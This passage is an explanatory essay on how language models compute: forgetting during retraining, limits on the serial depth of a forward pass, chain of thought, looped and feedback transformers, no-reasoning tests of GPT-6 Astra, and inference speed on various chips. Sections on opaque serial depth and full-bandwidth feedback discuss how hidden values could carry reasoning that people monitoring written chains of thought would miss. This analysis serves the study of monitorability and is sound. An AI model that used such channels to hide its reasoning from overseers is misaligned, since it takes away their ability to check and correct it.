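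The damage happens because many different abilities depend on the same weights. Training on new material changes the weights in whatever way improves predictions of that material, and nothing in the objective preserves a fact that doesn't appear there. Adding a file to a disk, by contrast, leaves the other files unchanged.

*Beyond Static Models* (2026) surveys research from 2020 to early 2026 and sorts methods by whether old and new knowledge conflict, stay separate or merge. One long-standing approach is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. Replay requires suitable old examples, but people who adapt an open model rarely have its original training data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) looks at self-generated replay, where the model produces its own rehearsal material. A model can't easily rehearse what it no longer produces, so rare facts seem most at risk.

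Other methods keep new knowledge separate, for example by freezing the original weights and training a small adapter for each new subject. But the number of adapters grows, and the system needs a way to select which ones to use when a question involves several subjects.

A more mathematical approach, which appears among the work that *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) draws on, restricts how the weights may change. Suppose one layer computes y = Wx, where W is a grid of weights and x is the layer's input. Training replaces W with W + ΔW. If the change satisfies

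ΔW x = 0

for every old input x, then the layer's output for those inputs stays exactly the same. For example, if the only old input was (1, 0), the second column of W can change freely, because the old input multiplies it by zero. The catch is that each independent old input removes one direction in which the weights can change. A layer with 4,096 inputs has no freedom left after 4,096 independent old ones, and a language model has seen trillions of tokens. Practical methods therefore protect the most important directions and accept some damage in the rest.

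Reading usually leaves a model's weights unchanged, but a few experimental designs change some of them as they read. In Titans, which Google researchers introduced in 2025, a small memory network keeps training as text comes in. The memory network's size is limited too, so it has to forget some things to make room for others.

Commercial practice suggests that none of these methods can yet replace periodic retraining. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 with a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, so the model can learn about events in August only through its context. Companies may have other reasons for keeping the weights fixed. Anthropic's tests and assessments of this model before release fill about 200 pages, and the company would have to repeat many of them regularly if every conversation changed the model's weights.

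### Compared with people and with computers

Bostrom put human working memory at four or five items. A context window of a million tokens holds roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. A leading model can quote from almost any page of that text, which no person could do from memory. This comparison slightly overstates the model's advantage, because the context window also serves the purpose of papers on a desk, and a person with the papers could look up the exact wording too.

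People retain what they learn much better than models do. An accountant who spends a day on a client's books remembers the client's habits the following week, without rereading anything and usually without forgetting how to handle other clients. The accountant will have forgotten most of the exact figures, but a model in a new conversation has neither the figures nor the habits.

An ordinary computer is more exact than a language model. It returns the same bits from a given address until a program overwrites them, and it can keep a file for years. It can find every occurrence of a word in 4 MB of text in a few milliseconds. But a search for "Dresden" would find nothing in a text that mentions only the Semper Opera House, while a language model has a reasonable chance of making the connection.

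## How many steps can a model take before it writes anything?

Bostrom inferred that a human brain can fit only about a hundred sequential steps into a second, because neurons are slow. A language model has a similar limit because its number of layers is fixed. Google's Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers. The chip could perform billions more steps, but the program has to pick a token after the 62nd layer.

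A model uses the same number of layers for a hard question as for an easy one, and for a long prompt as for a short one. Within a pass, each position in the text can use what the layer below computed at earlier positions, so information moves up through the layers but never back down. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer input as making the computation wider but not deeper. This limit matters less for problems whose steps can run in parallel.

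### Work that cannot be shared out

One person adding eight numbers in order needs seven additions, each using the result of the one before. A group can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair, which takes three rounds. For a thousand numbers, a large enough group needs 10 rounds, while one person needs 999 additions in a row. Computer scientists describe such procedures as circuits, diagrams that show which simple operations use the results of others. A circuit's size is its number of operations, and its depth is the number of operations on the longest path from an input to the output. Adding processors can reduce the time needed to the depth, but no further.

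Suppose a dodecahedron, a solid with 12 identical faces, goes through a series of rotations, and a group of people must work out which of its 60 possible orientations it ends in. Here too, they can combine the rotations in pairs, then combine the results, so n rotations take about log₂ n rounds. But the order of rotations matters, and complexity theorists widely believe that no circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve this problem for series of every length. Addition is easier, because a circuit of fixed depth can add any quantity of numbers if its gates can each count many inputs at once.

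Some calculations seem almost impossible to shorten. One example is squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, and repeating. Starting from 5 and dividing by 23 gives 2, 4, 16, 3 and 9. If the divisor is the product of two large secret primes, the only known way to get the millionth result is to go through nearly all the earlier ones. Cryptographers have used this to design puzzles that take about the same time to solve however many computers someone has.

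### What one pass can compute

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Problems in this class can be solved by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input grows, whose size grows no faster than some power of the input length, and whose gates can check whether enough of their inputs are 1. The proof assumes that every value inside the network has a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the number of input tokens. That is enough to identify any position in the text. Real models use a fixed number of bits, usually 16 or 32.

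If some problems that computers can solve efficiently lie outside TC⁰, as most theorists believe, then no such transformer can solve every system of linear equations, however well it is trained. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that this limit reflects a "parallelism tradeoff". Transformers train quickly because chips can process all the positions in a text at once, and any design that allows this may be about as shallow.

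*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found a tighter limit by assuming a fixed number of bits and rounding after every operation, as real chips do. Such a transformer belongs to a weaker class, AC⁰, whose gates cannot count. For long enough inputs, it can't even tell whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s.

These theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, and a transformer may solve the same problems easily when the input is short. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculated how short the input must be for any task that involves reading symbols one by one and keeping track of a fixed set of states, such as the orientations of the dodecahedron. In their construction, 32 layers are enough for strings of 107 symbols and 80 layers for strings of 440,000, so every four extra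 layers double the length. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, so the theoretical limit hardly matters in practice for this kind of task.

However, the calculation shows only that suitable weights exist, and trained networks do much worse. He and colleagues trained small transformers on a problem equivalent to the dodecahedron, giving them the correct orientation after every rotation as feedback. In a single pass, networks with two layers could follow about 8 rotations, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110. Doubling the depth multiplied the number of rotations by nearly four, which suggests that the networks had learned to combine some rotations in parallel. On much longer inputs, their final answers were no better than guesses.

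### How written steps add depth

A chain of thought gets around this limit by adding passes. Li and colleagues proved that with T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can imitate any circuit of T gates. Each token records the output of one gate, and the next pass looks up the values that the next gate needs. Suppose the circuit checks whether x is 0 and y is 1, and both are true. The model first writes 1 for "not x", then reads that 1 together with y and writes 1 for the answer. Li and colleagues say that writing the token "resets the depth", because the first layer can now use a value that took all the layers to compute.

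Writing out steps helps much only if the number of steps grows fast enough with the length of the problem, n. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that about log n steps add little. With about n steps, a transformer can follow the dodecahedron through any number of rotations. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of n, a transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in time that also grows as a fixed power of n.

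Both proofs use somewhat idealised models. Merrill and Sabharwal assume attention that divides its weight equally among the best matches and ignores everything else, along with a slightly unusual way of rescaling values between layers. Li and colleagues allow a different set of weights for each input length. Whether training would produce such weights is a separate question, as it is for the hand-built computers of Giannou and Percepta.

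Small networks often need to write out the steps to solve serial problems. Li and colleagues trained transformers on repeated squaring and found that even a single layer could learn it with written steps, while networks without written steps struggled. They used prime divisors, which allow a mathematical shortcut, so their version of the problem is less strictly serial than the cryptographers' version. The networks evidently did not learn the shortcut.

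He and colleagues tested networks on the dodecahedron problem. Networks that wrote down every orientation made no errors at any length up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced this chain of thought with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. Networks that skipped some of the orientations also did no better than guessing, even though networks of the same depth could follow about 30 rotations in one pass, so their failure was probably due to training rather than depth.

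He and his colleagues also erased the reasoning of four open models just before they answered mathematics problems. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. The models still solved 13% to 33% of the problems, and the largest model did best. These models had learned to reason before answering, so the test may understate what a model trained to answer immediately could do.

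The researchers then kept only part of the reasoning. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B solved 13% of the problems from a 2024 American competition when given the first quarter of the reasoning, 33% when given half and 60% when given three-quarters. The kept text already stated the answer in 16%, 38% and 68% of cases, respectively. So even with three-quarters of the reasoning, the model could rarely complete the remaining steps without writing them out.

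A chain of thought also gives a model more tokens to compute with, regardless of their content. In theory, meaningless tokens let a model do more computation in parallel but don't add steps in sequence. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that adding text such as "Filler: 1 2 3" before the answer raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition problems. Models released before 2024 gained nothing from filler. The improvement fits the theory if some of the problems have parts that a model can work on in parallel. The improvement is far smaller than the effect of real reasoning in He and colleagues' tests.

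### Counting the steps in Gemma 3

The number of layers is a crude measure of depth, because one layer contains many operations and engineers disagree about what counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, instead counted operations that take at most two numbers, such as one addition or one multiplication. They define opaque serial depth as the longest chain of dependent operations that does not pass through readable text. For an ordinary transformer, this is the depth of one forward pass, and it grows as

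depth = O(L(log T + log D))

where L is the number of layers, T is the number of tokens in the context, D is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token, and O(…) means "at most proportional to". The logarithms come from adding in pairs. Every layer adds up lists of about D numbers, and attention also adds across up to T tokens.

For Gemma 3 27B, Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, calculated an upper limit by hand:

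depth ≤ 11,322 + 20 log₂ T

Of the model's 62 layers, 52 use only recent tokens and contribute 185 operations each. The other 10 can use the whole context and contribute 165 + 2 log₂ T each. The 2 log₂ T term comes from adding across all T tokens twice, once to make the attention weights sum to 1 and once to average the values. Turning a token into numbers at the start and scoring the vocabulary at the end take another 52 operations. At the full context of 128,000 tokens, log₂ T rounds up to 17, and the total is 11,322 + 340 = 11,662. At 1,000 tokens it would be 11,522, so a context 128 times as long makes the pass only about 1% deeper.

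A processor running at Bostrom's figure of 2 billion cycles a second, with one operation per cycle, would finish 11,662 dependent operations in about 6 microseconds. A real forward pass takes far longer, partly because the chip has to fetch billions of weights from memory.

The difference between Gemma and the brain is smaller than 11,662 steps against 100. A neuron combines signals from thousands of others in what Bostrom would count as one step, and a layer does something similar. If each layer counts as one step, Gemma takes 62 steps per token, which is not far from the brain's hundred per second.

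The figure of 11,662 is only an upper limit, since a cleverer circuit might compute the same function with less depth. Much of it also goes on routine work such as rescaling values, so it says little about how many steps of reasoning fit into a pass. It depends on the definition of an operation, too. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count any function of two 32-bit numbers as one operation. For a standard transformer, they estimate the depth as

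L × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17)

with each logarithm rounded up. Gemma 3 27B represents each token with 5,376 numbers, so this gives 62 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,332, less than half the other figure.

Ratios between models are therefore more informative than totals, as long as both numbers come from the same method. Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that depth closely tracks the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. By their count, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. They admit that their definition overstates the depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which runs long chains of operations that involve very little computation.

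Developers have mostly added depth by letting models write more. A 1,000-token chain of thought lets Gemma 3 27B perform up to 11.7 million dependent operations, but each pass has to express its result as a token for the next pass to use.

### Tests that forbid written reasoning

Researchers test how much a model can do in one pass by giving it problems and making it answer immediately. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about 3.5 minutes of human work this way on easy competition mathematics. Roughly, this means it solved half of the problems that would take a person that long. A language model estimated the human times, so the figure is fairly rough. Minutes are also a poor measure of serial depth, because a person may spend most of them on calculations that a network has memorised or can do in parallel.

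Questions that link several facts are a more direct test. In September 2026, Subramani compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts, running each prompt at least 20 times on both models. Subramani instructed the models not to reason, and OpenAI's software reported that neither had used hidden reasoning tokens. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

Four of the prompts were versions of the same question. The shortest asks which chemical element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. The longer versions make the model identify Belgrade first. One describes it as the capital furthest downstream on the Danube, another replaces the Danube with the longest river through Ulm, and the last replaces Ulm with Albert Einstein's birthplace.

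| Where the question starts | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% | 20 |

A model of this size should have learned where Einstein was born, so the fall from 62% to 20% seems to come from running out of steps rather than from missing knowledge. The small difference between the Danube and Ulm could easily be chance.

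Subramani concluded that Astra can link about four or five facts when some of them are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. Subramani also said that the test was unsystematic, had no error bars and used unrealistic questions, and that Astra may have reached some answers without taking every step. Both models failed completely on a coded message. Subramani mentions early indications that Astra can do 30 minutes of human work without written reasoning. Astra's failures on the factual questions fit poorly with those indications, because a person who knew the facts could answer any of the questions in under two minutes. Competition problems probably allow more parallel work and more use of familiar patterns than these questions do.

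LatentMathBench, another informal test from the same month, doesn't require factual knowledge. It generates long lists of small calculations, such as subtracting d from b and then adding the result to c, and the model has to give one final value. In the original version, the lists at which Astra's success rate fell to 50% were about four times as long as those for Sol, and seven times as long as those for GPT-4.

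The test's creator then noticed that Astra could sometimes predict the result of a long list without doing all the steps. Division tends to produce small numbers, which makes the final value easier to guess. A revised version used only addition, subtraction and exclusive-or, an operation that compares two numbers bit by bit. These operations can produce any value, so guessing helps much less. All the models did worse on the revised version, but Astra still led by a factor of about three. The test did not cover Anthropic's newest models, because Anthropic's systems blocked the requests.

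Neither test is precise, but their results are consistent with the larger comparison of 37 benchmarks, in which Astra also improved most on tasks with several steps in sequence. Astra can probably do considerably more serial work before writing than earlier OpenAI models.

### Sending results back to the first layer

A network can take more steps before writing if it uses its layers more than once for each token, as looped transformers do. Running 60 layers twice gives the same depth as running 120 different layers once, but needs only half as many weights. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if the number of loops grows with log n, a single set of weights can follow the dodecahedron through any number of rotations, which no fixed number of layers can do under the usual conjectures.

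Looping may be especially useful for linking facts. To name the river that flows through Einstein's birthplace, a model has to work out that he was born in Ulm before it can look up the river. If the weights that store the second fact are in an earlier layer than the one where "Ulm" emerges, an ordinary model has already run that layer. A looped model runs it again on the next round and can then use "Ulm" to look up the river.

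Other designs carry hidden results from one token to the next, whereas an ordinary transformer returns only the chosen token to the first layer. Gemma 3 has 262,144 (2¹⁸) possible tokens, so each can carry at most 18 bits. The last layer of the 27B model produces 5,376 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 86,000 bits, and nearly all of this is lost when the program picks a token. The KV cache keeps values from each pass, but a value computed in one layer is available only to the layers above it.

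Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, feed the last layer's output back to the bottom along with the token. The input to the next pass is

(W_H h) ⊙ σ(W_G e)

Here h is the last layer's output from the previous pass, e is the list of numbers that represents the chosen token, and W_H and W_G are grids of trained weights. The function σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. In effect, the token controls how much of each part of the hidden result gets through. This adds less than 1% to the computation in a pass.

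Feedback makes training more difficult. An ordinary transformer can process every position in a training text at once, because no position depends on the output of another's last layer. Feedback removes that advantage, much as the parallelism tradeoff predicts. Wang and colleagues at Microsoft approximate the feedback by running the whole text through the network, shifting the outputs along by one position, and running it again. They use these extra passes only late in training. Using three passes on just 3% of the batches kept the feedback stable over far longer stretches than the model had trained on.

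Their models have a billion parameters and perform about as well as ordinary ones trained on 1.5 times as much text. They also often write shorter reasoning, as one would expect if some of the reasoning had moved into the hidden values. It is unclear whether the gains hold for much larger models.

Wang and colleagues write that this design adds essentially no depth when the model generates text, while Sheffield and colleagues count it among the designs that would increase depth enormously. Both are right, but about different quantities. An ordinary model that writes 1,000 tokens already performs 1,000 passes in sequence, and feedback does not change that number. But every link between passes in the ordinary model is a readable token, while the full-bandwidth model can carry a chain of reasoning through all 1,000 passes as hidden values. People who monitor a model by reading its reasoning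 could miss most of that chain.

Some looped models could have the same property, depending on how they save space in the cache. Suppose a model loops ten times per token but keeps only five sets of cached values, so that the sixth loop overwrites the first. When the next token goes through its first loop, it reads what the previous token computed in its sixth. Because late loops feed early ones, the hidden chain of steps can grow with every token, even though each token gets only ten loops.

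### How deep is GPT-6 Astra?

OpenAI has not published Astra's design. Some news reports suggest that it is a looped transformer, and its results without written reasoning made researchers take the idea seriously. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded to the concerns by saying that the depth of the company's current leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". According to Subramani, OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater intelligence and denies that recurrence is the cause. Subramani found this unsatisfying, because some specific mechanism must let the model look up and combine more facts in one pass.

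Pachocki's statement is consistent with a fairly large increase in depth. Sheffield and colleagues point out that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. In He and colleagues' small networks, doubling the depth nearly quadrupled the number of rotations a network could follow. If large models behave at all similarly, doubling the depth would be enough to explain Astra's threefold lead on LatentMathBench.

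Subramani favours a different explanation, that looping helps more than the added depth would suggest. Each loop gives the model another chance to look up stored facts and passes on a full set of hidden values instead of a single token. If so, two models of equal depth could differ greatly in how many facts they can link, and Pachocki's factor of two would be much less reassuring. This is plausible for the Einstein question, but it explains less about LatentMathBench, where the model has almost no facts to look up.

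Pachocki's wording also leaves unclear whether the factor of two applies to one token or to a whole response. The difference would matter if Astra's cache let hidden results build up from token to token. The published tests show little sign of this. LatentMathBench lists its calculations in order, so a model that could carry hidden work forward without limit could do each one as it read, and might be expected to manage far more than three times as many as Sol. But the tests can't rule out this capacity, because a model can have a capacity that it didn't learn to use in training.

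Even a large increase in depth would leave Astra far from the serial speed of its hardware. Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed model were more than twice as deep as the deepest open one. A model twice as deep would need about 34,000 dependent operations, which a 2-gigahertz processor could complete in 17 microseconds at one operation per cycle.

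## How fast does a model think in real time?

If a forward pass took 17 microseconds, a model could write about 59,000 tokens a second. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives a top speed of 750 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol, up to 14 times the model's standard speed, which would therefore be about 54. Both are serial speeds for one conversation, and both are far below what the chip's clock speed seems to allow.

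### Why clock speed says so little

A model's speed depends on how long a whole pass through the network takes, and most of that time is spent moving numbers rather than calculating with them. Bostrom's figures suggest that a digital mind could think ten million times as fast as a person, but they compare neurons with processor clock cycles, and neither produces a thought on its own.

Kimi K2.6, an open model from Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. At 8 bits each, these take up 32 GB. An ordinary AI chip has far too little memory beside its arithmetic circuits to hold them, so it has to read them from separate memory for every token. At 8 TB a second, about the rate of a recent Nvidia chip, this takes 4 milliseconds, or 8 million cycles of a 2-gigahertz clock. That limits the model to 250 tokens a second, even without any other delay.

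The arithmetic is quick. A pass needs about two operations per weight, or 64 billion in all. In *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study of hardware limits by Nvidia's research group, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) assume a chip that performs 2.25 quadrillion of these operations a second. At that rate, the arithmetic for a pass would take under 30 microseconds. They calculate that when a system serves only a few users, its main arithmetic units are busy at most 1% of the time.

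Unlike a model, a brain doesn't have to fetch its connection strengths from memory, because each connection between neurons holds its own. A fairer comparison therefore ignores clock speed and counts each layer as one step, as with Gemma. A 60-layer model running at 250 tokens a second gets through 15,000 layers a second, compared with Bostrom's figure of about a hundred sequential steps a second for a brain. By this very rough measure the model is 150 times as fast, an advantage of about two orders of magnitude compared with Bostrom's seven.

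The idle arithmetic units are useful when many people use the model at once. Having read a weight, the chip can apply it to tokens from many conversations before reading the next. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives a formula for how many conversations can share a read before the arithmetic takes longer than the reading:

batch size = (bytes per weight × operations per second) / (2 × bytes read per second)

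On Nvidia's H100 chip with 16-bit weights, about 300 conversations can share each read of the weights before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. By this simple estimate, sharing multiplies total throughput by about 300 but doesn't make any single conversation faster.

### Splitting a model across chips

To speed up one conversation, engineers can divide the weights among several chips that read in parallel. Eight chips would read Kimi's 32 GB in 0.5 milliseconds instead of 4, which raises the maximum speed from 250 tokens a second to 2,000. If nothing else took time, 80 chips would raise it to 20,000.

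However, the chips must keep exchanging results. When several chips share one large multiplication, each gets only part of the answer, and they have to add the parts together before the next multiplication can start. An ordinary layer has four multiplications that must wait for one another. Erdil supposes that the chips pass results around a ring, at about 1 microsecond per hop. The results go round twice, and with a good division of the work each ring contains only about √N of the N chips. This gives

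time per token = layers × 4 × 2 µs × (√N − 1) + size of weights / (N × memory speed)

The second term shrinks as N grows, but the first term gets larger. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and 140 GB of weights, and an H100 reads 3.3 TB a second, so the formula gives these results:

| H100 chips | Reading weights | Exchanging results | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
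| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

Adding chips beyond 26 makes this model slower. A large cluster would connect its chips in a better pattern than a ring, so the estimated drop in speed at 100 chips is probably too steep, but the delay still grows with the number of chips.

With the best number of chips, the time per token falls roughly with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth cuts the time by only about 20%. Erdil compares this with chips from Groq, which have up to 80 TB a second of memory bandwidth, 24 times as much as an H100. The cube root of 24 is 2.9, so Groq's chips should be roughly 2.9 times as fast. Groq's service was two to three times as fast as the best one on Nvidia chips.

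Larger models are slower. Because designers add width as well as layers, Erdil's formula implies that time per token grows only with the square root of the number of parameters. Google's measurements of its PaLM models fit this well. The largest had 540 billion parameters, 67 times as many as the smallest, and took 8 times as long per token.

Estimates of the absolute limit vary a lot more. For Llama 3.1 405B, a more detailed version of Erdil's model gives at most 122 tokens a second on H100s, while Davies and colleagues give about 750 on 128 newer chips. The newer chips have somewhat faster memory, but the main disagreement is about delays. Erdil took them from the settings of Nvidia's software, which imply about 7 microseconds to start each exchange and 4 to start each multiplication. Davies and colleagues assume 1.5 microseconds per exchange, based on the fastest links that engineers have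 demonstrated, and leave out software overhead, so their figure is best read as what very good engineering might achieve.

Speculative decoding lets a large model generate more than one token per pass. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. This takes hardly longer than producing one token, since the chips read the weights only once. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, which it replaces with its own choice. The acceptance rule ensures that the text follows exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone. If the large model accepts each drafted token 80% of the time, a four-token draft yields about three tokens per pass. Erdil estimates that the method can double the speed at the same cost.

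### How fast current systems are

The fastest services for large models avoid separate memory chips. Cerebras makes a processor the size of a dinner plate from an entire silicon wafer, with 44 GB of memory beside the circuits that use it. VentureBeat (2026) reported in May that about 20 of these systems ran Kimi K2.6 at 981 tokens a second, as measured by Artificial Analysis. This was 6.7 times the speed of the fastest provider using ordinary AI chips and 23 times the median. Cerebras hardware also runs GPT-5.6 Sol at 750 tokens a second. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026), published in August, puts this at 11 times the speed of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which implies a little under 70 tokens a second for Fable.

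Small models can go much faster. The start-up Taalas builds chips with one model's weights fixed in the circuitry, so the chip doesn't need to load them. In February 2026, Taalas reported about 17,000 tokens a second for Llama 3.1 8B. The drawback is that each new model needs a new chip.

| Model | Hardware | Tokens a second for one user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | not specified | about 54 |
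| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | Cerebras | up to 750 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Cerebras CS-3 | 981 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Cerebras CS-4 | over 4,400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Taalas | about 17,000 |

*4,400 tokens a second will not fix your agent’s last 18 boots* (Nakamura, 2026) reports that the figure for gpt-oss-120b is Cerebras's claim for the CS-4, which it announced in August. The CS-4 shows that faster memory alone has a limited effect on a model's speed. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) reports that Cerebras advertises about 2,000 times the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's Rubin chip, but only up to 30 times the speed for a user.

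Xie and colleagues expect the CS-4 to reach nearly 4,000 tokens a second on leading models. This may be optimistic, since their figure for the previous machine is 2,000, about twice what Cerebras had delivered on Kimi. For 2027, Cerebras' *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026) sets targets of up to 5,000 on the largest models and 10,000 on smaller open ones. Davies and colleagues had expected 1,500 to 2,800 from near-future hardware and thought that 10,000 would need smaller models, shorter contexts or better algorithms. Taalas' result is consistent with their view, since it passed 10,000 with a model of only 8 billion parameters.

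Ordinary AI chips have also turned out to be able to run models faster than people thought. In August, Xie and colleagues estimated that Nvidia's Blackwell chips could theoretically generate at most 200 tokens a second per user, and realistically 100. Six weeks later, OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Astra on Blackwell chips at up to 8 times its standard speed (Harris, 2026, *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*). This would exceed 200 tokens a second if Astra's standard speed is above 25, which seems very likely. OpenAI attributes the gain to software that its own models helped to optimise. Some of it may also come from putting fewer users on each chip, which costs more but requires no new technique.

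### Speaking, reading and ten bits a second

People speak English at about 150 words a minute and read it at about 250. At three words to every four tokens, those rates are 3.3 and 5.6 tokens a second. GPT-5.6 Sol writes 16 times as fast as a person talks at its standard speed, and 225 times as fast at 750 tokens a second.

Models have a larger advantage in reading, because the network can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel. In the test of Kimi on Cerebras hardware, the prompt had 10,000 tokens, which would take a person half an hour to read. The model read it, reasoned and wrote a 500-token answer in 5.6 seconds.

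The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister measured human speed more generally in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024). They estimated how much information people express through their actions in tasks such as typing, playing video games and solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, and found about 10 bits a second in almost every case. A fast typist, for example, writes 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second, and each character of English carries about one bit. The senses take in something like a billion bits a second, so people express almost none of that information in their actions.

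By the same reckoning, a token of about four characters carries 4 bits, so a model that writes 750 tokens a second produces 3,000 bits a second, 300 times the human rate. This doesn't show that the model thinks 300 times as fast, because Zheng and Meister's measure counts only the choices expressed in the output and leaves out the work of making them. A chess player who spends ten minutes thinking about which of 30 legal moves to make expresses only about 5 bits, less than a hundredth of a bit per second.

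The work behind a token varies just as much. Writing "of" after "the capital" takes a model almost no thought, but when it answers Subramani's question about the airport in Belgrade without reasoning, a single token may depend on several linked facts. A model may need thousands of tokens to multiply two long numbers, while a person who sees that 99 × 101 is 100² − 1 needs only a moment. Tokens also aren't comparable between models, because each company divides text in its own way. If a newer model solves a problem in half as many tokens, at the same number of tokens per second, it thinks twice as fast from the user's point of view.

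### How long a whole task takes

Users have to wait for a model to finish reasoning before they get its full answer. Kimi's official service took 163.7 seconds to return a 500-token answer, while Cerebras took 5.6 seconds. Averaged over the whole wait, the official service delivered 3 tokens of answer per second, about the speed of human speech, and Cerebras delivered 89, less than a tenth of its advertised 981. At the advertised speed, Cerebras would write the answer in about half a second, so about 90% of its 5.6 seconds went on reading the prompt and reasoning.

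Tasks that involve other software take much longer. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can work on a computer using the screen, mouse and keyboard. OpenAI simulated how long each task would take and found that GPT-6 Astra needed roughly 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6%, while GPT-5.6 Sol needed roughly 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. At its standard speed, Sol could write 130,000 tokens in 40 minutes, more than many novels contain. But an agent also has to wait for pages to load and programs to respond.

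A faster model would shorten only the part of the 40 minutes spent generating tokens. If that were half, a model 8 times as fast would cut those 20 minutes to 2.5, but the whole task would still take 22.5 minutes, a speedup of only 1.8 times. Even with an infinitely fast model, it would take 20 minutes. If generation took 90% of the time, the same eightfold increase in model speed would cut the task to 8.5 minutes. Improving the surrounding software can therefore matter as much as faster chips. OpenAI reports that Astra, together with an update to the program that controls the computer, completed tasks on a web-browsing test 1.9 times as fast as Sol.

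Some delays are outside the AI company's control. Nakamura describes how Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, tracked down a fault in a graphics driver with the help of an AI. The fix was one line long, but finding it took 24 debugging patches and 18 restarts of the operating system. If each restart and test took five minutes, together they would take an hour and a half, however quickly the AI wrote the patches.

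A faster model can still change how people work when the model is the slow part. OpenAI says its researchers often used to start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next morning, and that with the faster version of Sol they are beginning to fit several rounds into a working day. OpenAI is describing its own product, and an experiment that needs six hours of computing will still take six hours. But much of research is searching, reading logs and deciding what to try next, and a faster model does these more quickly.

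### How much faster could models get?

Physics does not require a model to take a millisecond per token. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, enough to cross most data centres, so today's delays between chips come mostly from switches, conversions and software. Cerebras cut the delay between its wafers from 5 microseconds to 3 in one generation, and to 2 with direct links. Xie and colleagues call this a modest improvement, because several competitors now quote switching delays in nanoseconds.

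In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, the writer Gwern Branwen starts from a demonstration in which Cerebras hardware ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at 1,500 tokens a second and finished a programming task in about 1.5 seconds. Branwen lists ten ways to go faster and guesses that together they could cut the time to about 10 milliseconds, which is how long a virtual-reality headset has to draw a new image. For example, engineers could run the chips at higher clock speeds with stronger cooling, or build the weights into the circuits, as Taalas has since done. They could also design a programming language in which a whole program takes only a few tokens, and train the model to do most of its reasoning without writing it out.

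Branwen cares about speed because an AI no more intelligent than a person could still be much faster, and speed can make up for a lack of intelligence. A robot hand with a fast camera wins every game of rock-paper-scissors by waiting to see which shape its opponent is forming. In high-frequency trading, being a nanosecond ahead can decide who gets most of the trades.

The argument is convincing about what physics allows, but the 10-millisecond figure is a guess that depends on multiplying the gains from many separate methods. Several of those methods also change the model. Pruning a model or training a smaller one to imitate it reduces the number of weights, and so the number of facts the model can hold. Hidden reasoning would be fast, but people couldn't monitor it by reading it. So the fastest possible AI might be a narrower model that writes certain kinds of program almost instantly, and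 probably not today's leading model sped up 150 times. The narrower model would be enough for some of the contests Branwen has in mind.

### What speed costs

For now, the stronger limit on speed is cost. Davies and colleagues calculate that, with short contexts, 128 chips running Llama 3 70B could give a single user about 2,100 tokens a second. The same chips could serve nearly 20,000 users at 42 tokens a second each, for a total of 822,000 tokens a second. Each token would therefore cost almost 400 times as much with a single user.

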